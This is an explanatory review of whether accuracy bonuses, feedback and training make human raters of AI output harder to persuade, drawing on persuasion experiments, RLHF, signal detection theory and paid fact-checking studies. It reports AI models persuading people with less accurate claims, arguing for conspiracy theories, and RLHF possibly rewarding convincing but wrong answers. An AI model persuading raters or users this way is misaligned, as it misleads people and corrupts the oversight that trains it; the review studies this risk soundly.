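# Do Accuracy Pay, Feedback and Training Make Human Raters Harder to Persuade?

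## What persuasion experiments measure and what paid raters do

AI persuasion is the change in people's beliefs or attitudes after they read text written by an AI system or talk with one. Researchers measure it mostly with online survey experiments. Raters, also called annotators, are paid to judge AI text, and developers use their verdicts to train and evaluate AI systems. If AI text can shift a survey participant's opinion, it might also shift a rater's verdict, and a developer who trains on such verdicts may end up rewarding answers that are convincing but wrong. Whether the survey results carry over to raters depends on how similar the two situations are. Employers often screen, instruct and check raters, and some pay them for accuracy, while survey participants usually get the same fee whatever they answer.

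### The survey participant

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported three of the largest experiments on the subject in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they recruited British adults through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for money. The reported total is 76,977 participants, but some people joined more than one study, so the number of individuals is 42,357.

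Each participant was randomly assigned one of 707 political statements, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if this makes food, fuel and housing more expensive. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported the proposal, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences, then explained their ratings in a text box. Next, they had a conversation of two to ten turns with one of 19 language models. In the treatment group, researchers had instructed the model to persuade the participant to agree with the statement. The control group received no political persuasion, and most of its participants chatted with a model about a harmless topic, such as cats or Android phones. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again on the same three scales.

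The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. The control group is needed because people's answers can drift when they are asked the same question twice. By this measure, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by about 11.8 points. A 200-word message from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with that model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the first study a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

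Participants received a fixed show-up fee and could stop after two turns without losing it, though on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Survey participants are usually paid, so the common practice of calling them "unpaid" to distinguish them from paid raters is wrong. They lack an accuracy incentive, meaning a payment that depends on giving correct answers. The study also included an attention check, and a language model screened out people who could not write a coherent sentence or two about what they would change in the world.

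The researchers could not have paid participants for accuracy in these experiments, because a question like "do you support this policy?" has no correct answer. They had no reference answer, which is the answer that counts as correct when someone scores a judge. ("Judge" here means anyone who decides whether a claim or an answer is correct, in an experiment or at work.) Survey participants and raters therefore differ in their task as well as their pay. Participants reported an attitude, whereas a rater often has to say whether something is true.

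Experiments on factual beliefs come closer to the rater's task. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. In the first study, which used a version of the model without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The second study used the standard model and found similar changes, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. These are before-and-after changes, without a comparison group that heard no argument, so drift could account for a little of either figure, but not for the gap of about 25 points between the two randomly assigned groups.

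### The rater

Hackenburg and colleagues also hired two professional fact-checkers, whose task was much closer to rating than the participants' was. The team gave them 198 messages that GPT-4o had written to participants and asked them to count the checkable claims and score each for accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers used these scores to test an automated fact-checker.

Most rating feeds into training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters are predicted to approve. A model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one or grades each. Developers use many such verdicts to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the usual version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

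1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so equal scores mean an even chance, and the chance climbs towards certainty as A's lead grows. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. From that point the reward model stands in for the raters on a vast number of answers that no rater will ever see. This is why the kind of error matters. Careless slips in both directions partly cancel out over thousands of verdicts. A steady leaning towards wrong answers that sound well informed does not cancel, and the reward model picks it up as part of what raters like.

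Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's attitude would move. At each turn, they generated a dozen or more candidate replies and sent the participant the one the model scored highest. With the open models in their second study, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The method differs from RLHF because the scores only selected among replies and did not change the model that wrote them. The target was also attitude change, whereas raters are normally told to judge quality or correctness. But if raters respond to persuasive text as participants do, ordinary RLHF could also make output more persuasive and slightly less accurate without anyone intending it.

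### A question about moderators

A moderator is a condition that makes an effect larger or smaller, and the survey experiments have already found several. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence raised its average effect to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be persuasive. Giving it personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Participants who initially disagreed with the statement moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants, perhaps partly because they had further to move. The experiments could not test whether pay is a moderator because everyone worked for a fixed fee.

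The question is whether accuracy incentives, feedback and training, alone or together, shrink the persuasion effect, which is different from whether they make raters more accurate. In an invented example, judges on a flat fee get 60% of items right when they see no message and 45% right when they see a misleading one, while judges paid for accuracy get 70% and 55%. Accuracy pay has made the judges better at the job, which is worth the money if the employer only wants fewer errors. But the message lowers accuracy by 15 points in both groups, so accuracy pay has not reduced the persuasion effect. Showing that it does requires an experiment that varies the message and the payment separately, and many otherwise good studies vary only one.

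It is reasonable to expect professional conditions to help. A rater who loses money or work over a bad verdict has a reason to check a claim before accepting it, while an experiment participant risks nothing by moving a slider ten points to the right. A rater who has seen past mistakes may also know what to look for. Costello and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less gullible than others assume and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. If true claims generally have better evidence behind them, raters who pay closer attention should be more likely to reach the truth. Consistent with this, shifts of 40 points or more in their first study were twice as common among people who heard the case against the conspiracy theory (16%) as among people who heard the case for it (8%).

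More diligent raters could instead be easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When they told the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A conscientious rater will read every claim, and may be persuaded more as a result unless they also have the time and knowledge to check them. Costello and colleagues also worry that a model arguing for something false is free to make whatever argument is most compelling. On average, their participants moved about as far towards conspiracy theories when the model argued for them as they moved away when it argued against them.

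Both expectations are plausible, and each could hold for different tasks. Pay might matter a lot when a quick search can settle the question and hardly at all when nothing can. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which judges who are paid for accuracy are shown AI arguments.

### Discernment and response bias

Suppose that after a training course raters accept fewer wrong answers. Has the course worked? That depends on what happened to the right ones.

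Let H be the share of true items that a judge accepts and F the share of false items that the same judge accepts. F is the false positive rate. It can fall because the judge has become better at telling true from false, which is discernment, or because the judge now rejects more of everything, which is a change in response bias. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, separates the two. The theory treats each item as giving the judge some impression of plausibility, a point along a line. True items land higher on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts whatever lands above a threshold. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, two quantities then describe the judge:

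d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discernment is measured by d′, the distance between the average true item and the average false item. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell them apart. Response bias is measured by c, the position of the threshold relative to the point where accepting and rejecting are equally favoured. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting, and a positive c means the judge leans towards rejecting. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply the same formulas to news, where H is the share of real stories that people call real and F is the share of fake stories that they call real.

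Now take a judge who goes through the training course with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True items accepted (H) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False items accepted (F) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Share of verdicts correct, if half the items are true | 70% | 70% |

After the course, the judge accepts ten percentage points fewer of the false items, but also ten points fewer of the true ones. Reporting only the first figure would make the course look like a success. Before the course z(H) was 0.84 and z(F) was −0.25, so d′ was 1.09. Afterwards d′ is 1.05, so the judge is no better at telling true items from false ones, and if anything slightly worse. The change is in c, because the judge has become more cautious and no longer leans towards accepting or rejecting items.

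Caution can still be useful, though it should not be mistaken for skill. The same shift would raise the share of correct verdicts from 64% to 70% if only a fifth of the items were true, but lower it from 76% to 70% if four fifths were true. An employer who knows that most of the answers are wrong, or that accepting a wrong one is very harmful, may be happy to pay for caution.

Misinformation research has had trouble establishing whether training improves discrimination between true and false content or only makes people more suspicious. In a meta-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, reported in *Re-examining the bad news game*, a popular game for teaching people to spot manipulation mostly made players more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*,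 reanalysed 33 experiments on such games and videos and did find better discrimination. News readers may already be suspicious enough. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, found across many studies that people can tell true news from false, and that they err by doubting too much.

The formulas assume that impressions of true and false items both follow normal curves with the same spread. If they don't, d′ changes with the threshold, and this problem cannot be detected from accept-or-reject data. It can be detected from graded ratings, because each step on the scale serves as a separate threshold and the results trace a curve of H against F. The area under that curve measures discernment without assuming one particular threshold. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. Higham recommends it over the more common comparison of average ratings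 for true and false items, which can show an improvement in discernment when there was none.

*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates the overall threshold for accepting claims from "myside" bias, the tendency to accept claims that agree with one's own views. On contested subjects, a judge with a neutral overall threshold (c = 0) can still accept false claims that fit their views and reject true ones that don't.

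Persuasion can change either c or d′. If every answer comes with a polished justification, a judge may accept more of the right ones and more of the wrong ones, which lowers c and can leave d′ unchanged. If the justifications increase acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones, d′ falls. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects in an experiment that attaches messages only to wrong answers.

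The difference matters for RLHF in practice because raters often compare two answers. A rater who is suspicious of everything is equally suspicious of both, so the general threshold doesn't affect the choice. Under the assumptions above, a judge who sees one true and one false answer side by side should pick the true one with a probability equal to the area under the standard normal curve below d′/√2. For the judge in the table, that is 78% before the course and 77% after it. The added caution would change many accept-or-reject verdicts but make almost no difference to which answer wins a comparison.

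## Why payment or skill might weaken persuasion, in theory

Extra caution barely affects which of two answers a rater prefers, so if payment protects raters from persuasion, it must do so in some other way. Paying for accuracy can change how sincerely raters report their beliefs, how much effort they put into checking, and how willing they are to use someone else's answer. More effort should make raters harder to mislead, but more willingness to use others' answers could have the opposite effect.

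### Sincerity, effort and borrowed answers

Sincerity matters most in political surveys, where some people engage in expressive responding, which means giving the answer that signals loyalty instead of the one they believe or could work out. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, give the example of a Republican who knows that unemployment fell under President Obama but says that it rose. If correct answers earn a bonus, that response forfeits the money. The bonus also gives a Republican who doesn't know the figure a reason to think harder. In experiments that Bullock and Lenz review, Prior and colleagues offered some participants $1 or $2 for each correct answer about the economy. Without the bonus, errors that favoured the participant's own party were 12 percentage points more common than errors that favoured the other party, and with it the gap was 6 points. Because honesty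 and harder thinking look alike in the data, these figures can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

A bonus can also make people work harder without changing their conclusions. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports an experiment by the political scientist Matthew Graham, who asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet published. Graham offered a random subset $2 for a correct prediction. Those offered the bonus spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look things up. Republicans were still more optimistic than Democrats, by 0.38 standard deviations with the bonus and 0.44 without it, and the change in the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

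For most rating work, sincerity is probably the least important of these effects. A rater gains nothing by misreporting which solution to an algebra problem they believe is correct, and a rater convinced by a wrong answer is already sincere. Sincerity could matter more in persuasion experiments, where some participants may change their reported belief after a conversation out of politeness or because they guess what the researchers hope to find. An accuracy bonus would discourage that and shrink the measured persuasion effect without making anyone harder to persuade.

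Payment may also make raters more willing to use other people's answers, since a rater who wants the bonus cares whether an answer is right, not whose it is. Bullock and Lenz point out that wanting to be accurate can even widen partisan differences, because someone who has no idea what happened to inflation under President Reagan may guess from their general opinion of Republican governments. Similarly, a rater who cannot follow a proof may have no better guess than that the AI got it right. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman tested this possibility in 1996, with people rather than an AI as the source of influence.

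### When ability is the limit

Payment does not directly supply skill. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for performing well, and the most common result was no change in average performance. They explain the mixed results by comparing mental effort to labour in production and know-how to capital, which they call "cognitive capital". Tasks need different amounts of each. Payment increases effort, so it helps when a lack of effort is limiting performance.

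In one experiment, Libby and Lipe showed people 28 procedures that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Those who earned money for each procedure they remembered worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0, compared with 9.8 for people on a flat fee. The gap was smaller, 16.3 against 15.8, when people only had to recognise the procedures on a new list, because effort helps much less with recognition than with searching memory.

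Payment also does little when people already perform almost as well as possible, or when the task is too hard for them. In Samuelson and Bazerman's notoriously difficult problem about bidding for a company, people did no better when they bid with real money. Awasthi and Pratt paid $2.42 for each correct answer to judgment problems, and the share of people making errors fell only from 46% to 41%. Among those who scored high on a test of perceptual differentiation, which Camerer and Hogarth treat as one measure of intelligence, the share fell from 44% to 21%. The others did not improve. If raters resemble these participants, the same bonus could make some of them much better and not help the rest.

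Camerer and Hogarth call their review informal, and it mainly covers studies they already knew and studies from four economics journals. Some of the null results may come from experiments too small to detect a difference. They also cite a more formal meta-analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, in which 41 studies measured the quantity of people's work and only six measured its quality. Pay clearly raised quantity but had weak effects on quality, which is discouraging because quality is what matters in rating.

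Training and feedback aim to improve skill, which payment does not directly change. Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of practice in some experiments had about as much effect as tripling the pay. They expect feedback and payment to work better together, since money is unlikely to help people who never find out how their earlier decisions turned out. They also warn that skill stays fixed during an experiment lasting an hour or two. A rater who earns accuracy bonuses for months has a reason to study, so short experiments could understate the effect of payment on raters at work.

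### A model of following and checking

A small model shows how effort, borrowed answers and ability interact. An item has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand to be correct. The AI gives one of them, and the judge puts the probability that it is right at a. The judge can also check the item, which gives the right answer with probability q whether or not the AI is right.

If the check and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the AI is right and the check wrong is a(1 − q). The chance of the reverse is q(1 − a). The judge should therefore follow the AI when

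a(1 − q) > q(1 − a),

which simplifies to a > q. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the human and the AI disagree. For the ideal judge in this model, that probability is 1 when a is greater than q and 0 when it is smaller.

A judge who checks, and follows the better source when the check and the AI disagree, is right with probability a or q, whichever is larger. A judge who takes the AI's answer without checking is right with probability a. If a correct verdict earns a bonus B, checking raises the expected bonus by B × (q − a) when q is larger than a, and by nothing otherwise. The judge should check when that gain outweighs the time and tedium of checking.

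Suppose a judge earns $1 for each correct verdict, the AI is right 70% of the time, and a check is right 85% of the time. In 100 items the AI makes 30 mistakes, and the check catches 25.5 of them on average. It also wrongly rejects 10.5 of the AI's 70 correct answers. The net gain is 15 correct verdicts, so checking is worth 15 cents an item. If each check costs the judge 5 cents' worth of time, any bonus above about 33 cents makes checking worthwhile. A judge on a flat fee who cares only about money and ease will skip the check and accept all of the AI's mistakes, while a judge who checks will accept 15% of them.

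If the AI is instead right 90% of the time and the check is unchanged, then out of 100 answers the check would catch 8.5 of the AI's 10 mistakes but reject 13.5 of its 90 correct answers. The AI is therefore still more likely to be right when the check contradicts it, and the judge should follow it anyway. Because checking never changes the verdict, even a $1,000 bonus would not make it worthwhile.

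In the last case, the item is so hard that effort only raises the judge's accuracy from 55% to 58%, while the AI is right 70% of the time. The effort would earn a judge working alone 3 cents, but it earns nothing extra when the AI's answer is available, because the AI is more accurate than the judge with or without the effort.

| AI's accuracy (a) | Accuracy of the check (q) | What to do in a disagreement | Value of checking with a $1 bonus | Best achievable accuracy | AI mistakes accepted |
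|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | Trust the check | 15 cents | 85% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | Follow the AI | Nothing | 90% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | Follow the AI | Nothing | 70% | 100% |

On the hard item, payment can make the judge easier to influence. Imagine a careless judge whose hunches are right 55% of the time. When a hunch conflicts with the AI's answer, the judge follows each half the time. That judge gets 62.5% of items right and accepts 72.5% of the AI's mistakes. A judge who wants the bonus should follow the AI every time. This raises accuracy to 70%, but it also increases over-reliance, because the judge now accepts all of the AI's mistakes.

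*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes between grading reliance by outcome, where accepting a wrong answer is always over-reliance, and grading it by strategy, where deferring is appropriate whenever the AI's expected performance is better than the person's. The second judge is behaving well by the strategy standard. But a developer who collects ratings for RLHF has to care about the outcome, because the reward model learns from a wrong verdict however sensible the rater was to give it. The developer also had the AI's opinion already, and would be paying for it again if raters paid for accuracy responded by deferring to the AI.

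### What payment and training should do

Payment should therefore reduce the AI's influence when judges can check an item well enough to be more accurate than the AI, and may increase it when they cannot. If an experiment uses only one type of item, researchers could easily find either result and mistake it for a general rule.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar condition that includes penalties. A person should accept the AI's answer if the AI's accuracy is at least their own accuracy minus λ/(γ + β), where λ is the cost of effort, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for an incorrect one. A rational person may therefore defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are, because doing so saves effort. Raising the reward or the penalty shrinks the accuracy gap they should tolerate, but however high the stakes, they should still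 accept the answer of an AI that is at least as accurate as they are.

The first half of the prediction has some direct support. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also treat reliance as a choice in which people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort it takes. They asked 114 people to find the exits of large mazes with help from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Participants followed its wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Anyone willing to trace the path can check a maze, so payment ought to work on this kind of item.

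Evidence on the second half is more divided. Camerer and Hogarth describe experiments in which people repeatedly bet on which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on at random 60% of the time, the best strategy is to bet on red every time, but people often split their bets. When researchers raised the payment, people bet on red more consistently, much as the ideal judge follows a better-informed AI. In another experiment, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a formula for predicting which students would win honours, and told them that it was right 70% of the time and hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Rating seems closer to the honours task, because raters can reason about each answer in a way that nobody can about a random light, so paid raters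 may overrule an AI that they would do better to follow.

Training can make payment more effective. Suppose a course raises the accuracy of a careful check on the hard item from 58% to 80%. With a $1 bonus, checking is now worth 10 cents, whereas before the course no bonus could have justified it. Without the bonus, a trained rater might still not bother to check. Payment and training could each have no effect alone but work well together, so experiments that test only one of them could underestimate both.

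Better AI weakens the incentive to check its answers. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse a more favourable kind of check, one that sometimes catches the AI's mistakes but never spoils a correct answer. Such a check always raises a rater's expected pay, but by less as the AI improves. If it catches 85% of mistakes and each correct answer earns a $1 bonus, it is worth 8.5 cents an item when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and less than a cent when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises in proportion to correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes that depend only on accuracy can slow this growth but cannot stop it. They propose planting wrong AI answers among the real ones and paying a bonus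 for correcting them, so that the reward for effort depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes.

### No bonus without a reference answer

An accuracy bonus requires what Bullock and Lenz call a factual question, which is one about a statement whose truth people can learn. Someone also has to know the answer by the time the payment is due. These requirements rule out questions about policy attitudes, like those in the survey experiments, and questions of pure taste, such as which of two poems is more moving.

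Money can change the answers to such questions, but nobody can tell whether the new answers are better. In a study that Camerer and Hogarth include, 31% of people said they would buy a product when the question was hypothetical, but only 9% bought it when the offer was real. Making the offer real is useful for predicting sales, but the result doesn't show that the 9% who bought had better taste.

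Many rating tasks mix the two kinds of question. A rater may have to decide whether a medical answer is accurate and whether its tone is kind, and an expert could settle only the first. Holstein and colleagues note that bonuses are harder to implement when people judge subjective quality or when outcomes take a long time to appear. An employer could instead pay raters for agreeing with one another, but that rewards them for predicting other raters' verdicts rather than judging the answer.

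Even for factual questions, a bonus rewards judges for matching the reference answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Judges who suspect that their scorers see the facts differently also have a reason to report what they think the scorers believe.

### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that the check and the AI make independent errors. With two options, the rule for disagreements does not need this assumption, because the source with the better overall record is still more likely to be right. But if the two tend to make errors on the same items, their agreement is weaker evidence. In the first worked case, a verdict they agree on is right 93% of the time if their errors are independent, but 82% of the time if all of the judge's errors fall on items that the AI also gets wrong. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*,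 study people who treat an AI's recommendation as separate evidence when it partly rests on information they already have. Such people count the shared information twice, and in the paper's model a weak AI can make their decisions worse than if they had no AI.

Persuasion creates a more serious form of dependence, because a judge who reads the AI's argument before checking may check less well. Suppose that in the first case the argument leads the judge to confirm 95% of the AI's correct answers but catch only half of its mistakes. The judge is then right 81.5% of the time, and checking is still worth 11.5 cents. If the argument is so convincing that the judge catches only a tenth of the mistakes, accuracy falls to 69.5%, slightly below what the judge would get by accepting the AI's answers without checking.

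The model also treats every check as equally informative, but in practice some checks are conclusive and others leave the judge guessing. Suppose a check is conclusive on 70 items in 100 and no better than a coin toss on the other 30, so it is right 85% of the time on average. A judge who can tell these items apart should trust the conclusive results and follow the AI on the rest. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the judge will then be right 97% of the time, which makes checking worth 7 cents instead of the zero in the simple model. Raters can therefore be useful even when the AI is more accurate than they are, provided they know when they have found a real mistake.

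Judges may also be wrong about a. If the AI is right 70% of the time but writes so fluently that the judge puts it at 90%, the judge will see no point in a check that is right 85% of the time. A larger bonus won't help, because 90% still looks better than 85%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models when a worker should stop checking AI drafts, points out that workers can estimate the AI's error rate only from drafts that someone has audited. It predicts that too much trust makes work faster and worse. Feedback may therefore help even if it teaches raters nothing about the subject, because it can show them how often the AI is wrong. Raters also need to know their own accuracy. The paid participants in the honours experiment knew how good the formula was, so presumably they overestimated themselves.

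Finally, people have motives other than money. Camerer and Hogarth note that volunteers for experiments often want to do well anyway, so a bonus adds less motivation. A flat-fee participant who enjoys puzzles may check every item, and a rater with no accuracy bonus may check because bad work could cost them the job. In the model, B must include everything the judge gains from being right, including pride and continued employment. An experiment that adds a dollar to an already large B may find no effect of payment even if people respond to incentives as the model predicts.

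## Experiments that pay people to tell true news from false

News headlines suit experiments on accuracy pay because people can judge them without training and fact-checkers can supply the reference answers. Pfänder and Altay pooled experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations on average. Participants were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, and were particularly sceptical of news that went against their politics. Because people already doubt too much, a bonus that only made them more suspicious would worsen this bias.

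### Which mistakes payment corrects

Between November 2020 and May 2022, a team led from the University of Cambridge ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged eight true and eight false headlines that looked like Facebook posts, with a picture and usually the name of a website. In an earlier test, half of each set had seemed more believable to Democrats than to Republicans, and the other half more believable to Republicans. One true headline was about Facebook taking down Trump adverts with symbols once used by Nazis, and one false headline was about a White House chef who quit because Trump ate only fast food.

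In the first experiment, half of the 462 participants could earn up to $1 for judging the headlines correctly. They averaged 11.01 correct answers out of 16 (69%), compared with 10.43 (65%) for the others. Their partisan bias, measured as the number of headlines they accepted that suited their own party minus the number they accepted that suited the other party, was 31% lower, at 1.31 headlines compared with 1.91. The bonus was only 50 cents for 13 correct answers and $1 for 15, so a participant with an average score earned no bonus.

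Nearly all the improvement came from true headlines that suited the other party. Participants without a bonus accepted 38% of them, and those with a bonus accepted 52%. Each participant saw four such headlines, so this difference accounts for about 0.53 of the total gain of 0.58 correct answers per person. The bonus did not significantly change how often people accepted false headlines, whichever party the headlines suited. In the pooled data from the four experiments, participants with a bonus were more likely to accept every one of the eight true headlines. They were also more likely to accept one of the eight false headlines, and not significantly less likely to accept any of the others.

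Paying people therefore led them to accept more true items and left the false positive rate roughly unchanged. This is still better discernment, as the team's signal detection analysis confirmed. It would help an employer whose raters compare two answers, because a rater who gives the correct answer more credit will choose it more often. But resisting a persuasive wrong answer requires rejecting falsehoods, and the bonus did not make people better at that. The experiments also did not measure persuasion, because nobody argued for the headlines.

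The team suspected that website names might explain why payment affected only true news. True stories tend to come from outlets people recognise, such as the New York Times, and a participant without a bonus might dismiss a story because of its outlet. In the third experiment, the team greyed out the names for some of the 921 participants. The effects of payment looked smaller without the names, but the sample was too small to tell whether that was chance. The answer would matter for rating work, because AI answers usually don't carry the name of a newspaper the rater distrusts.

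Payment seemed to help conservatives more than liberals. With a bonus, conservatives' average score rose from 9.26 to 10.12, which closed about half of the gap with liberals who got no bonus and scored 10.93. The team found no sign that the benefit depended on political knowledge or on performance in a short test of careful reasoning. But they estimated that they would have needed about 6,000 participants to detect such differences in discernment reliably, and the pooled analysis had 2,092.

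### Paying for something other than accuracy

The second experiment, with 998 participants, added a bonus of up to $1 for predicting how well each article would be received on social media by members of the participant's own party. Some people could earn only this bonus. Others could also earn the accuracy bonus, and they predicted their party's reaction before judging whether the headline was true.

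| Bonus | Average correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.02 |
| For accuracy | 11.01 |
| For predicting their party's reaction | 9.78 |
| For both | 10.42 |

People who earned both bonuses did significantly worse than those paid only for accuracy, and not significantly better than those with no bonus. Thinking about what their allies would like seems to have undone much of the benefit of accuracy pay. Paying raters for agreeing with one another could have a similar effect, since they too would divide their attention between what is true and what other people will say.

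The fourth experiment tested a way to motivate people without money. Some of its 983 participants read a short text about how much people value accuracy and how sharing false content damages a reputation. They also read that they would find out at the end how accurate they had been. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that favored the other party, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among people offered a cash bonus. The text did not significantly improve their overall discernment.

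The team used this result to answer the objection that paid participants may only be guessing what the fact-checkers think. The text-only group could not earn money by guessing, yet their answers moved in the same direction. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because these participants also expected a score, and someone who wants a good score has the same reason to guess the fact-checkers' opinion.

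### Whether paid judges look things up

A bonus could improve accuracy simply by getting people to search the web. To test this, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, showed each British participant one Facebook post about health, the pandemic or climate change and asked how scientifically valid it was. Participants had unlimited time and could search the web before answering. Everyone in the first experiment earned 70 pence, and some earned double if they were right.

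In the first experiment, with 2,384 participants, 78.2% of the group without a bonus and 80.1% of the bonus group judged the post correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. Some posts came from outlets that participants knew, and people relied heavily on those names. Two posts covered the same scientific article in similar words, but 91% of people judged the BBC News post correctly, compared with 77% for the Daily Mail post. The second experiment, with 3,003 participants, used posts from outlets that few people had heard of, and the bonus raised correct answers from 64.6% to 71.2%.

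Paid participants searched more and spent longer on the post, a median of 48 seconds compared with 33. Panizza and colleagues recorded whether people said they had used a search engine and looked past the first results, as professional fact-checkers do. They estimated that the extra use of these techniques accounted for only about 0.8 percentage points of the 6.6-point gain.

Results from another group in the same experiment also suggest that payment did not work mainly by making people search. These participants had no bonus but saw a pop-up with advice on how to check a claim. The pop-up increased the use of fact-checking techniques more than the bonus did, yet only 66.2% of the group answered correctly, five percentage points fewer than in the bonus group.

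Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues (2024), in *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online*, compared money with two cheaper ways to motivate people. They showed each of 3,999 British participants one post from an unfamiliar outlet and scored the answers from 1 (confidently wrong) to 6 (confidently right).

| Incentive | Average score | Extra use of search techniques |
|---|---|---|
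| None | 3.87 | – |
| "Your answer will inform other participants" | 3.95 | +1 point |
| "About 7 in 10 people got this right. What about you?" | 4.01 | None |
| Double pay for a correct answer | 4.22 | +4 points |

The comparison with other people's success helped a little, and knowing that others would rely on the answer made no reliable difference. Only money led more people to search, and 85% of those with a bonus still said they had used none of the search techniques. People who used them scored 0.54 points higher on average. If searching caused that whole difference, four more searchers per hundred people would raise the average by about 0.02 points, whereas the bonus raised it by 0.35.

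Most of the benefit must therefore come from something else, probably closer attention to the post and to what the participant already knows. These estimates could miss some of the times participants looked things up, since both studies counted specific techniques and relied on self-reports. A participant who clicked through and read the original article would not count as a searcher, though reading it might well have helped.

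### Paying for the check instead of the answer

If searching helps but a bonus for correct answers leads few people to do it, an employer could pay for the search itself. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,419 Americans and "cheapfakes", which are real photographs with misleading captions. A reverse image search, which finds where else a picture has appeared, is a good way to catch them. Most participants first saw a short guide to the method. They then judged four posts on a website built to resemble Facebook. One group could earn $1 for each post on which they ran a search, and another could earn $1 for each post they judged correctly. Two more groups could earn badges instead of money, one for searching and the other for correct judgments. Another group saw the guide but was offered no reward.

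The website recorded right-clicks on the pictures, which people use to open the search option. Among those who could earn money for searching, 86% right-clicked on all four pictures, compared with 57% of those who could earn money for correct answers. Another 27% of the second group never right-clicked. A technical fault meant the website had no such records for the group without a reward, so the experiment cannot show how much a bonus for correct answers increased searching.

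Accuracy followed a similar pattern. Qian and colleagues measured discernment as the difference between people's average ratings of accurate and misleading posts, on a scale from −4 to 4. The group without a reward scored −0.04, so they could not tell the two apart. Those paid for searching scored 0.25, which was significantly better. Those paid for correct answers scored 0.02, which was not, but the payment raised their confidence in their judgments by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

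A bonus for correct answers leads people to check only if they think they need to. Participants who trusted their first impression of a photograph may have seen no reason to search, even with a dollar offered for the right answer. Paying people to search avoids this problem because the employer decides that the check is worthwhile. But it also pays people who open the search results and ignore them, which may be one reason a group that searched almost every picture still scored only 0.25.

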